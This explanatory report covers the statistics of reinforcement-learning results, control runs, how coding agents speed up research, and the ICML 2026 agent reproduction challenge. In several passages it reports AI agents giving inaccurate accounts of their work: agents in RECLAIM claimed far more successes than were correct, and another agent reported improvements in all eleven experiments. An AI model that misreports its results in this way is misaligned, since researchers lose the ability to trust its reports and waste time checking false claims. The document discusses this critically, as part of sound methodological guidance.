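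Three seeds can confirm a small gain when scores vary very little between seeds. *PolicyLong* (2026) compared two ways of preparing long training documents, without reinforcement learning. Scores varied by no more than 0.16 points between seeds, and the gain of 1.67 points had a 95% interval of 1.19 to 2.14. The calculation paired runs that shared a seed, which helps if the shared seed raises or lowers both scores together. If it doesn't, pairing widens the interval. In the invented example, the interval would grow from ±4.5 to ±7.0 points. The researcher should decide whether to pair the runs before seeing the results.

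Testing on many benchmarks also increases the chance of a lucky result. If a method has no effect and the researcher runs six independent tests, the chance that at least one 95% confidence interval excludes zero is 26%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and recommends correcting for multiple comparisons.

### How the field learned to distrust single runs

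Researchers knew that random seeds could mislead them before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. There are 126 possible splits, and some will look far more different than others, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. But according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

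Henderson's team also found that one algorithm scored 44% higher than another on average on a walking task, but the 95% interval ran from 81% lower to 112% higher. Scores also varied between three published implementations of the same algorithm, which averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task with the same network size. A researcher could make a new method look good by comparing it with the weakest of the three.

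In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how unreliable comparisons based on a few runs were. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew a few runs at random to imitate a typical paper. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and reported the median score across games, but they estimated that a reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in the published scores may be better.

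Few researchers can run an experiment 100 times, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposes ways to draw more reliable conclusions from a handful of runs. It recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which varies less from one set of runs to the next. It also recommends plotting how scores are distributed across games and runs, and reporting a confidence interval with every average.

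A comparison of two methods should use the interval on the difference between their averages. In the invented example, each method's own average has an interval of about ±5 points. If the averages are 6 points apart, the two intervals overlap, but the interval on the difference runs from 1.5 to 10.5 points and excludes zero.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated their intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws the runs at random many times, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average varies. This works poorly with three runs of a single task, because only ten combinations are possible. Even with 26 games, they found that three runs gave intervals that were too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but allows the t formula when its assumptions fit the data. For three to five runs of a single task, the t formula is probably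 safer.

Some published gains also came from a change in scoring. The paper introducing the CURL algorithm reported the highest score reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored a rival algorithm, DER, the same way, DER did far better than CURL's published result.

### Gains that shrank under standard testing

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in language models trained for mathematics in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine released models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Averaging ten runs made the results much steadier, and the researchers recommend at least ten runs for small tests.

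Scores also depended on details that papers often leave out. The same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters with different GPUs. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampled answers are, moved scores by up to 15 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models with one standard setup. These are some of their results for models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with the standard deviation over ten test runs:

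| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Here Open-RS2 gained 2.6 points on AIME 2024, with a 95% interval of about ±6, so it may not have improved at all. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points, with an interval of about ±5.5, and was the only model in this group whose improvement Hochlehnert and colleagues considered robust across tests. These intervals account only for variation from sampling answers. Each model came from one training run, so the results can't show whether DeepScaleR's method would work as well with another seed.

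Models that started from the Qwen2.5-Math base versions improved more. Oat-Zero-7B, from Liu and colleagues' work on Dr. GRPO, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the untrained model. It gained 7 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025, from 8.7% to 8.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of overfitting to the older tests, although the newer test is also harder for these models.

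A starting score that is too low can make a gain look larger than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven popular papers with official scores and with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the untrained model's score was much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than a properly tested untrained model. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more reliable answer extraction could have produced the improvement without training.

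Reporting in 2026 is still uneven. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) averages results over five seeds but leaves standard deviations for a later version, though it notes that they matter especially for tests as small as AIME. In *What Broke & Why*, the ranking of models changed when the author expanded the evaluation from 36 samples to 500.

### Training with random rewards

Even a large gain that survives repeated testing may have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 in their setup.

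| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which was published after the Qwen models' training data was collected. Rewards other than the correct one changed the score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

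The baseline is part of the explanation. The same untrained model scored 64.3% in the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, about 15 points higher than in Shao's. Against that higher baseline, the coin-flip run gained about 6 points and the correct-reward run gained about 14. These gains are rough estimates because the two setups differ.

Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping explains the rest. With coin-flip rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out, but clipping upsets this balance. Once the probability has risen past an upper limit, rewards can no longer push it up but can still push it down. Past the lower limit, the opposite happens. A token that is already very probable can never pass the upper limit, so clipping can only block pushes that lower its probability. Training then strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B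 tends to write Python code in its reasoning, without running it, and 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Under random and wrong rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blamed contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a set newer than the models.

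Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Qwen improved steadily when trained on these problems with the correct reward, but unreliably with random rewards. This supports their explanation, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 because they involve only long calculations, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree with both accounts. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and reported that random rewards also produced gains in Llama and QwQ models. In their experiments, clipping made the policy more certain of its answers, which helps only under some conditions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found that the effect of random rewards on OLMo-2 depended on the model's state before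 training and on the prompt.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the answer, if random rewards can add 21 points, a gain on an old test with a Qwen model is weak evidence for any particular training method.

### Control runs

A control run repeats the experiment without the ingredient that is supposed to cause the gain.

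| Control | What to run | Result that weakens the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally tuned baseline | The baseline with the same prompt, sampling settings, answer limit and number of tuning attempts | The gain shrinks to within the range of chance |
| Random reward | The same code, data and number of updates, with rewards decided by coin flips | The score rises almost as much as with the correct reward |
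| Second model family | The same comparison on a Llama or OLMo model | The gain disappears |
| New questions | The same policies on questions written after the model's training data | The gain appears only on older tests |

The researcher should start with the baseline, since testing an untrained model takes minutes. They should try several prompts, including one with worked examples, use the best one, and set the output limit high enough for the model to finish its answers. If the claim is that one training method beats another, both methods need the same amount of tuning, or the one with more attempts may score higher by luck.

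A random-reward run takes as much compute as an ordinary training run. Suppose the correct reward adds 20 points and the random reward adds 15. The researcher should judge the method by the difference of about 5 points, because only that part of the gain depends on the reward being correct. The random-reward control needs several seeds too, because Wu and colleagues found training with random rewards unstable.

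In the Clip-Higher experiment, a coin-flip reward can help test whether clipping itself causes entropy to collapse. Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowers entropy even when the reward carries no information. If raising the upper clipping limit also prevents the collapse with this random reward, the result supports that explanation. One run at each limit would cost about $112.

If a method fails on a second model family, that narrows the paper's claim but doesn't refute it. The method may work only on models that already have a certain skill, in which case it would still be useful to someone training those models. Or the second model may need different settings or easier questions.

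### When the number does not match

A reproduced result can differ from the paper's for five reasons: the agent made an error, the paper omits a detail, one of the scores changed by chance, the experiment was too small to show the effect, or the claim is false. Salunkhe and colleagues could not choose among such explanations for the 76 faithful attempts that missed their targets. A researcher reproducing a single paper can usually rule some of them out.

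Chance is the easiest explanation to check. Many papers report a single run, which is as subject to chance as any reproduction run. If three reproduction runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, one more run could plausibly fall up to 9.9 points from their average, so a reported 50% may be consistent with a reproduced average of 44%. With ten runs and the same standard deviation, the figure drops to 4.7 points. A paper may also report its best run. The best of five is typically 1.2 standard deviations above the average, or 2.3 points here.

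If chance can't explain the gap, the researcher can use the authors' released weights and code to find where it comes from. The agent scores the weights with its own scoring program, then trains a model with the authors' code.

| Released weights | Authors' code, trained again | Agent's code | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miss the reported score | Not needed yet | Misses | The prompt, sampling settings or scorer differ from the paper's |
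| Match | Matches | Misses | The agent made an error, or the paper omits something that the authors' code does |
| Match | Misses | Misses | The software or settings differ from the original run, or the published run was unusually lucky |

In the second case, the agent can swap in the authors' components one at a time until the score recovers. If the paper or the agreed list of decisions specifies what the faulty component should have done, the agent made an error. If neither does, the paper omitted a detail.

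Without the authors' code, the baseline is the best clue to why a reproduction missed the published result. If the agent's baseline also misses its published score, the fault is probably in something both methods share, such as the data, prompt or scorer. If only the new method misses, the researcher should check that method's code and the decisions the paper left open. The agent can try the alternatives that might matter, but it has to confirm any match with new seeds.

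Reduced scale is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researcher can run the experiment at two affordable sizes, or train for longer, and see whether the gain grows as the conditions get closer to the paper's. If it does, scale is a plausible explanation. If neither size shows a gain, one might still appear in a much larger model, so the researcher can report only that the effect was absent at the sizes tested.

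Calling a claim false requires the most evidence. The experiment has to follow the paper's method at its original scale, with a matching baseline and enough seeds. The interval around the measured gain also has to exclude the gain the paper claims. If the reproduction finds a gain of 1 point with an interval of ±4.5, the interval runs from −3.5 to 5.5, which rules out a claimed gain of 8 points but not one of 2. An interval that includes zero is not enough to call the claim false, because a small experiment often fails to detect a real effect.

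A paper's reported number can be right even when its explanation is wrong. Suppose a method adds 20 points in every run, but adds nearly as much when rewards are assigned at random. The gain has been reproduced, but it isn't evidence that the method's reward teaches reasoning. The report should give separate verdicts on the number and the explanation.

### Writing to the authors

The researcher should email the authors early if a decision that affects the claim is missing from both the paper and the code, since an email takes less time than a training run. Otherwise, the researcher should wait until the baseline matches and the agent's code has passed its checks, but write before publishing a negative result. Raff's experience suggests that a reply often helps.

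A message to the paper's authors about a mismatch in scores should be short enough to answer in a few minutes. It should give the reported and reproduced scores, the number of seeds, and the settings and code. It should ask about specific choices, such as whether they scored the last saved version of the policy or the best one. If the agent drafts the message, the researcher should check it before sending it. If the authors don't answer, the cause of the mismatch remains unknown, and their silence is not evidence against the claim.

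### When a matching number comes from the wrong code

Shao's results show how easily a wrong implementation can match a paper's reported score. Rewarding correct answers brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 78.5%, so a relative tolerance of 5% would accept anything from 74.6% to 82.4%. Rewarding the model's own most common answer brought it to 76.5%. An agent that mistakenly rewarded the most common answer instead of the correct one would therefore have passed.

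A match is also weak evidence when the score hardly depends on the method. In short runs on GSM8K, GRPO and Dr. GRPO scored about the same, so an agent could implement either and match the other's score. Scores can also match because two errors cancel, for instance if the agent uses a weaker prompt and a more generous scorer.

A policy can get a good score while doing the wrong thing. In Henderson's experiments, a simulated swimmer could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve looked like progress, and only a video of the policy showed that it wasn't swimming.

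A run can match a paper's score for reasons other than the paper's method, so the researcher can test a second prediction that depends on the method working as described. Dr. GRPO should produce shorter wrong answers than GRPO. With dynamic sampling, every batch should contain only questions whose sampled answers received mixed rewards. The researcher can also train without the component being tested. If the score stays the same, matching the paper's score doesn't support a claim that the component caused the gain.

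## Effects on the speed of research

Control runs and repeated seeds take just as long when an agent launches them, so an agent can deliver a first answer much sooner without shortening the whole project by nearly as much. To judge how delegation affects the speed of research, it helps to measure separately the time until the first answer, the hours the researcher spends, and the time until other people can rely on the finding.

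The time an experiment takes and the time a researcher spends on it can differ a lot, as the Clip-Higher experiment shows. Training one small policy at each clipping limit takes about 14 hours on four GPUs, so a first answer could be ready the next day. If scores vary by 2 points between seeds, confirming a two-point gain in accuracy takes 34 runs, which would occupy the same GPUs for ten days. If the agent launches and watches the runs, the researcher might spend only a few hours on the first answer and not many more on the confirmation.

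### First answers

In February, Willison (2026) quoted the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on how his work had changed. To explore an idea, Papailiopoulos used to put something rough together himself or ask a student to run a short experiment, and he went deeper only if the result looked promising. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, and "a first answer comes back basically for free, in terms of human effort". The answer still takes a few days of GPU time, so he mainly saves his own and the student's labour.

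Other researchers also report that agents save them work. Karel D'Oosterlinck of OpenAI, in an account that Willison (2026) also quoted, uses Codex for one-off experiments in code he doesn't know. The agent reads the relevant internal discussions, collects useful changes from colleagues' experimental code and writes notes with links to its sources. It then sets up the experiment and chooses many hyperparameters that he could not have chosen without much more effort. This may save days of reading, but a researcher who wants to rely on the result still has to find out which of the agent's choices matter.

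In *My week using Claude Code*, haewonc, a researcher who works on protein structures, describes an experiment with two candidate architectures, two sensitive hyperparameters and six benchmarks. Claude Code implemented the architectures, wrote the script that ran all the combinations, and wrote the analysis when the runs finished a few hours later. Writing the analysis by hand would have taken about two hours. The analysis was also more rigorous, because haewonc could ask for a significance test on any small question that came up. But the agent never produced a good idea when asked to design a better method, and its unit tests were too simple to catch the errors that mattered.

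Agents can produce results quickly, but establishing a finding can take longer. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, 2026) used Claude Code to reproduce published baselines and then improve on them. The agent reported an improvement in all eleven experiments, each of which took no more than a working day. These improvements are the agent's own claims, however, and such claims were often wrong in *RECLAIM*. Similarly, the agent built Mishra-Sharma's cosmology program in days, but the program was not ready for production.

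### A simple model of the speed-up

Suppose a researcher delegates a share f of the time that a project used to take, and the agent does that share s times as fast. Checking the agent's work takes additional time c, measured as a share of the original project. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + c)

Without c, this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall speed-up. For example, a researcher has a project of 20 working days and delegates ten days of it to an agent. The agent does that work in two days, and checking it takes another two. The project now takes 14 days, a speed-up of 1.43 times.

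| Case | f | s | c | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 20-day project | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.43 |
| The agent works ten times faster still | 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 1.64 |
| Checking takes twice as long | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| Checking takes four times as long | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| The researcher delegates 80%, and checking grows in proportion | 0.8 | 5 | 0.16 | 1.92 |

A much faster agent shortens the project only a little, because the researcher still has to do ten days of their own work and check the agent's. Delegating more of the project saves more time, as long as the time spent checking doesn't grow faster than the delegated share.

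Checking takes longer when the agent's claims are unreliable, since the researcher also has to check the wrong ones. The agents in *RECLAIM* made at least 1.75 claims of success for every correct one. If each check takes two days, c rises from 0.1 to 0.175 and the speed-up falls to 1.29. MiniMax-M2.7 made at least 4.3 claims for every correct one. With an agent like that, the speed-up would be 0.97, slower than working alone, even before counting the agent's time on failed attempts.

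Training time also limits the speed-up. The six runs in *DAPO*'s ablation table, at the assumed 150 hours each, would take about 38 days one after another. If the project also includes the same 20 days of other work, it takes 58 days without an agent and 52 with one, a speed-up of 1.12. Even if the agent did its share of the work instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.16. Running all six at once would save about 31 days, compared with the agent's 6, but would need 768 GPUs.

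An agent can at least shorten the gaps between runs. Rahtz's runs took ten hours, so he could test about one guess a day. An agent that monitors the job overnight could start the next run as soon as the last one ends, which would double the number of guesses it could test, provided it doesn't spend the extra runs on bugs it has already encountered.

The agent's working time doesn't count toward the researcher's own hours if the researcher does something else meanwhile. In the 20-day project, the researcher works ten days on the undelegated half and two on checking, a saving of 40%. Someone with three such projects could do them in 36 days of work instead of 60, though each finding would still take at least 14 days from start to finish.

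Any values for f and s will soon be out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench, and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A researcher can get current values by recording the hours spent on instructions, checking and waiting in one or two projects.

### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies are the heaviest users of coding agents for research, and some now publish measurements. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as AI that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results.

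By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds a full workday. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had grown significantly since 2025, so agents may not be the main cause. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

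OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* concludes from the same chart that agents are much less independent than benchmarks suggest. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that in OpenAI's real research, agents reach 80% unaided success on tasks of about 15 minutes. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on its test tasks at three hours. Using a rule of thumb that converts benchmark scores into time horizons, Naam expects about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times his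 estimate for OpenAI's research.

The comparison is loose, as Naam acknowledges, because the tasks differ. Researchers may also redirect an agent that would have finished without help, so the rate of unaided success probably understates what agents can do. Still, a system that needs help with so many short tasks can't yet run a research project by itself, which is Naam's main point.

An agent that needs help can still save a researcher time. For example, if an agent completes a task that would take a researcher six hours, but the researcher spends 15 minutes on each of two interventions and an hour checking the result, the researcher saves four and a half hours. Naam's reading of the chart is therefore compatible with large time savings for individual researchers.

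### Anthropic's automation index and the factor of two

Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index rates the company's AI research and development work on a scale created by Epoch AI, a research organization. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal work records.

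In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The index measures how much AI contributes to the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% were a share of the original working hours and no longer took any human time, that part alone would make the work 1.35 times as fast. Someone still supervises it, which reduces the gain, but the work at AL3 adds a further gain that the index doesn't measure.

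According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but the company also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

Newer evidence weakens the claim that Anthropic had not reached a twofold acceleration. A METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, reviewing Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined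 tasks about twice as fast as before.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate and the employees' own. Together with Lorica's and Brinsa's figures, they show how much the answer depends on the method:

| Estimate for Anthropic | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
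| The same growth under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same growth with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have produced a factor of about 1.7.

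Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. The best available estimate is a speedup of about two times, but it applies to well-defined tasks at one company with enormous computing resources, so a researcher with four GPUs has no reason to expect the same speedup.

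The employees' estimate of a twelvefold speed-up is six times the measured acceleration. Both figures could be right if employees produce far more but computing capacity and other limits hold back the models' progress. According to the formula, a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the process, with no added checking, would double the overall pace. The employees may also be overestimating, since their figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls.

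### What people say about their own productivity

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April. It asked how AI affected their speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without it, and their value, meaning how much more useful work they produced with it. The median self-reported gain was a factor of 3 for speed but between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording of the question.

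The two answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher can build quickly with AI but that would have taken much longer by hand, so the gain in speed looks large. But if the dashboard isn't important to the project, the researcher would never have built it without AI, and the gain in value is small. A researcher who runs 20 additional experiments because they take so little effort may overestimate progress for the same reason.

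The value figures may also be too high. In METR's experiment with software developers in early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that result. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of these respondents, and was confident that both had overstated their gain.

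The sample also adds uncertainty, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Still, the median respondent saw the gain in value increasing over time, from 1.3 for March 2025 to 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but it has become harder to run. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that more developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured speed-up too low. METR also can't reliably measure how long each task takes when a developer has several agents running at once. Researchers who record their hours face the same problem, and may do better to count confirmed findings per month.

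### Where the bottleneck moves

When agents write code faster, checking often becomes the slowest step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. The company compared this to Amdahl's law. Besides reading the code, a researcher checking a reproduction has to trace the reported number and examine the baseline. *RECLAIM*'s figure of $66 per confirmed reproduction doesn't include that work.

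Researchers are now held up less by the need for some kinds of help from colleagues. At OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. If an agent can fix a failed installation within minutes, the experiment reaches the GPU queue sooner, and waiting for GPUs may then become the main source of delay.

Computing capacity can be scarce, as an episode at OpenAI suggests. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. This suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting for GPUs, and OpenAI's own interpretation supports that reading. Agents that prepare experiments faster would lengthen such a queue.

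More computing capacity can relieve this bottleneck, but it costs money. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion) summarizes an argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has become more expensive. Research can therefore make more progress per month without making more progress per dollar, which matters to anyone with a fixed budget.

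People still largely choose the research questions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. OpenAI's data also suggest that people mostly decide what to do, since high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of the text its agents produce.

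Cheap first answers make it harder to choose which results to confirm. Suppose a researcher has $10,000 a month for computing and tests ten ideas at the scale of the Clip-Higher experiment, running each idea and its baseline once. The ten tests cost $112 each, or $1,120 in total, and the remaining money pays for four confirmations of a two-point gain at about $1,900 each. If scores vary by 2 points between seeds and none of the ideas works, the most promising of the ten will look about 4 points better than its baseline by chance. The first answers alone are therefore a poor guide to which four ideas to confirm, and the researcher also has to judge which ideas are plausible and which would matter if they were true.

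## Effects on the quality of research and on researchers' understanding

Agents also make it practical to check other people's papers, because getting a first answer takes little work. From July 15 to August 2, 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 papers from ICML 2026 in a public challenge. By comparison, Raff attempted 255 papers by hand between 2012 and 2017. The challenge exposed errors that peer reviewers had missed, but it also produced hundreds of pairs of contradictory verdicts.

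### The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge

The organizers were AlphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing papers, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and datasets. Participants picked a paper, had an agent test its claims, and published a logbook, which is a public record of the attempt. There were 6,816 logbooks and 35,908 claims, or about five claims per logbook, according to Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge gave a verdict on each claim, with these results:

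| Result | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

A paper can appear in more than one row because one of its claims can hold while another fails. Many other cases were inconclusive, often because the authors had not released everything the agent needed or because the test was too small.

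The confirmed errors are the best argument for the challenge. They include a flawed theorem about robustness, counterexamples that appear too late for short experiments to find, and code whose loss function differed from the one in the theory. In another case, padding tokens (filler that makes texts the same length) distorted an evaluation. Some authors who were told of such findings confirmed them and began corrections.

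Human reviewers found that other claimed falsifications were wrong. Abid concludes that agents can help the field keep up with the number of papers, but that people still have to spot flawed assumptions, interpret behavior that appears only in long runs, and assess results that aren't numbers.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the instructions for participants' agents, required a separate page for each major claim. The agent ran its experiments through a tool that recorded the exact command, scripts, output and running time. It also had to publish its code, logs, data and saved models so others could rerun the work. A summary compared the attempt's scope, hardware and cost with those of a full replication.

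The agent had to run at least one experiment of substantial size for every claim where this was feasible. Otherwise, it had to label the result "toy" and explain what had prevented a larger test.

These rules cover most of the records a researcher needs to trace a number, but the guide sets no tolerance for what counts as a match. Its sample entry lists a score of 0.841 as "within noise" of a reported 0.843 but gives no estimate of the noise.

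Participants could also replace a commercial model with an open one of a similar class and still claim a full reproduction, as long as the model was not the paper's own contribution. This saves money, but the random-reward experiments by Shao and colleagues show how much a result can depend on the model family.

### What the points rewarded

Hugging Face (2026) scored participants on the judge's verdicts, giving two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a toy-scale reproduction and none for anything else. Giving equal credit to confirmations and falsifications was a good choice because it gave participants no reason to prefer either outcome.

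The points gave participants a reason to avoid compute-intensive claims. Suppose a full test of one claim takes 28 GPU-hours, like a single Clip-Higher run, and a toy version takes one. Per GPU-hour, the toy version earns one point and the full test earns 0.07. Participants without a large budget had little choice but to run toy versions. Hugging Face had allocated all 750 of its GPU credit slots by July 17, two days after the start, so at least 471 of the 1,221 participants received no credits.

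Some entries tested very little. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer ten mathematics problems as a stand-in for experiments from a paper about processing long texts, and did the same for a paper about dividing text generation between the cloud and local devices. The model solved 30% in one logbook and 70% in the other. It ran through Anthropic's ordinary interface, so neither score depended on the paper's method. JIghomena expected these logbooks to earn two and four points as toy-scale work, but these are not the judge's verdicts.

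At the top of the leaderboard, participants worked through papers very quickly. In a reply to a post by ProCreations, who was in second place before the organizers confirmed the winners, an unnamed commenter rebuilt the ranking from public files. This is an unofficial count, but it gives the right scores for both leaders under the official rules:

| Participant | Logbooks | Claims verified | Claims falsified | Toy | Inconclusive |
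| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ai-sherpa (first) | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 |
| ProCreations (second) | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 |

At 19 logbooks a day, someone working ten hours could spend about half an hour on each. The leader's agents also had 91% of their claims verified, but this rate isn't comparable to the 27% of papers that the best agent in *RECLAIM* reproduced, because participants chose their own papers and some claims required no experiment. For example, JIghomena had to test the claim that a benchmark contains two particular sets of questions, which anyone can confirm by opening the files.

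The commenter also found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The claims came from 240 papers, close to Abid's count of 242. The same model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations falsified, 142 had a "verified" verdict in someone else's logbook.

One of these disagreements concerned a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3 in 60 variations and found that the result failed. Another participant found that it held at four smaller values and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions because each fitted the evidence in its own logbook. Both participants earned two points, although ProCreations ran the better experiment. Each verdict therefore applies to only one logbook, and readers who want to know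 whether the paper is right have to compare the experiments.

According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), people had agreed to check the winners' logbooks, but most papers received only an automated verdict. The full record of the agent's session, where a shortcut would be easiest to find, was required only for two special prizes.

### Whether cheap checking improves the record

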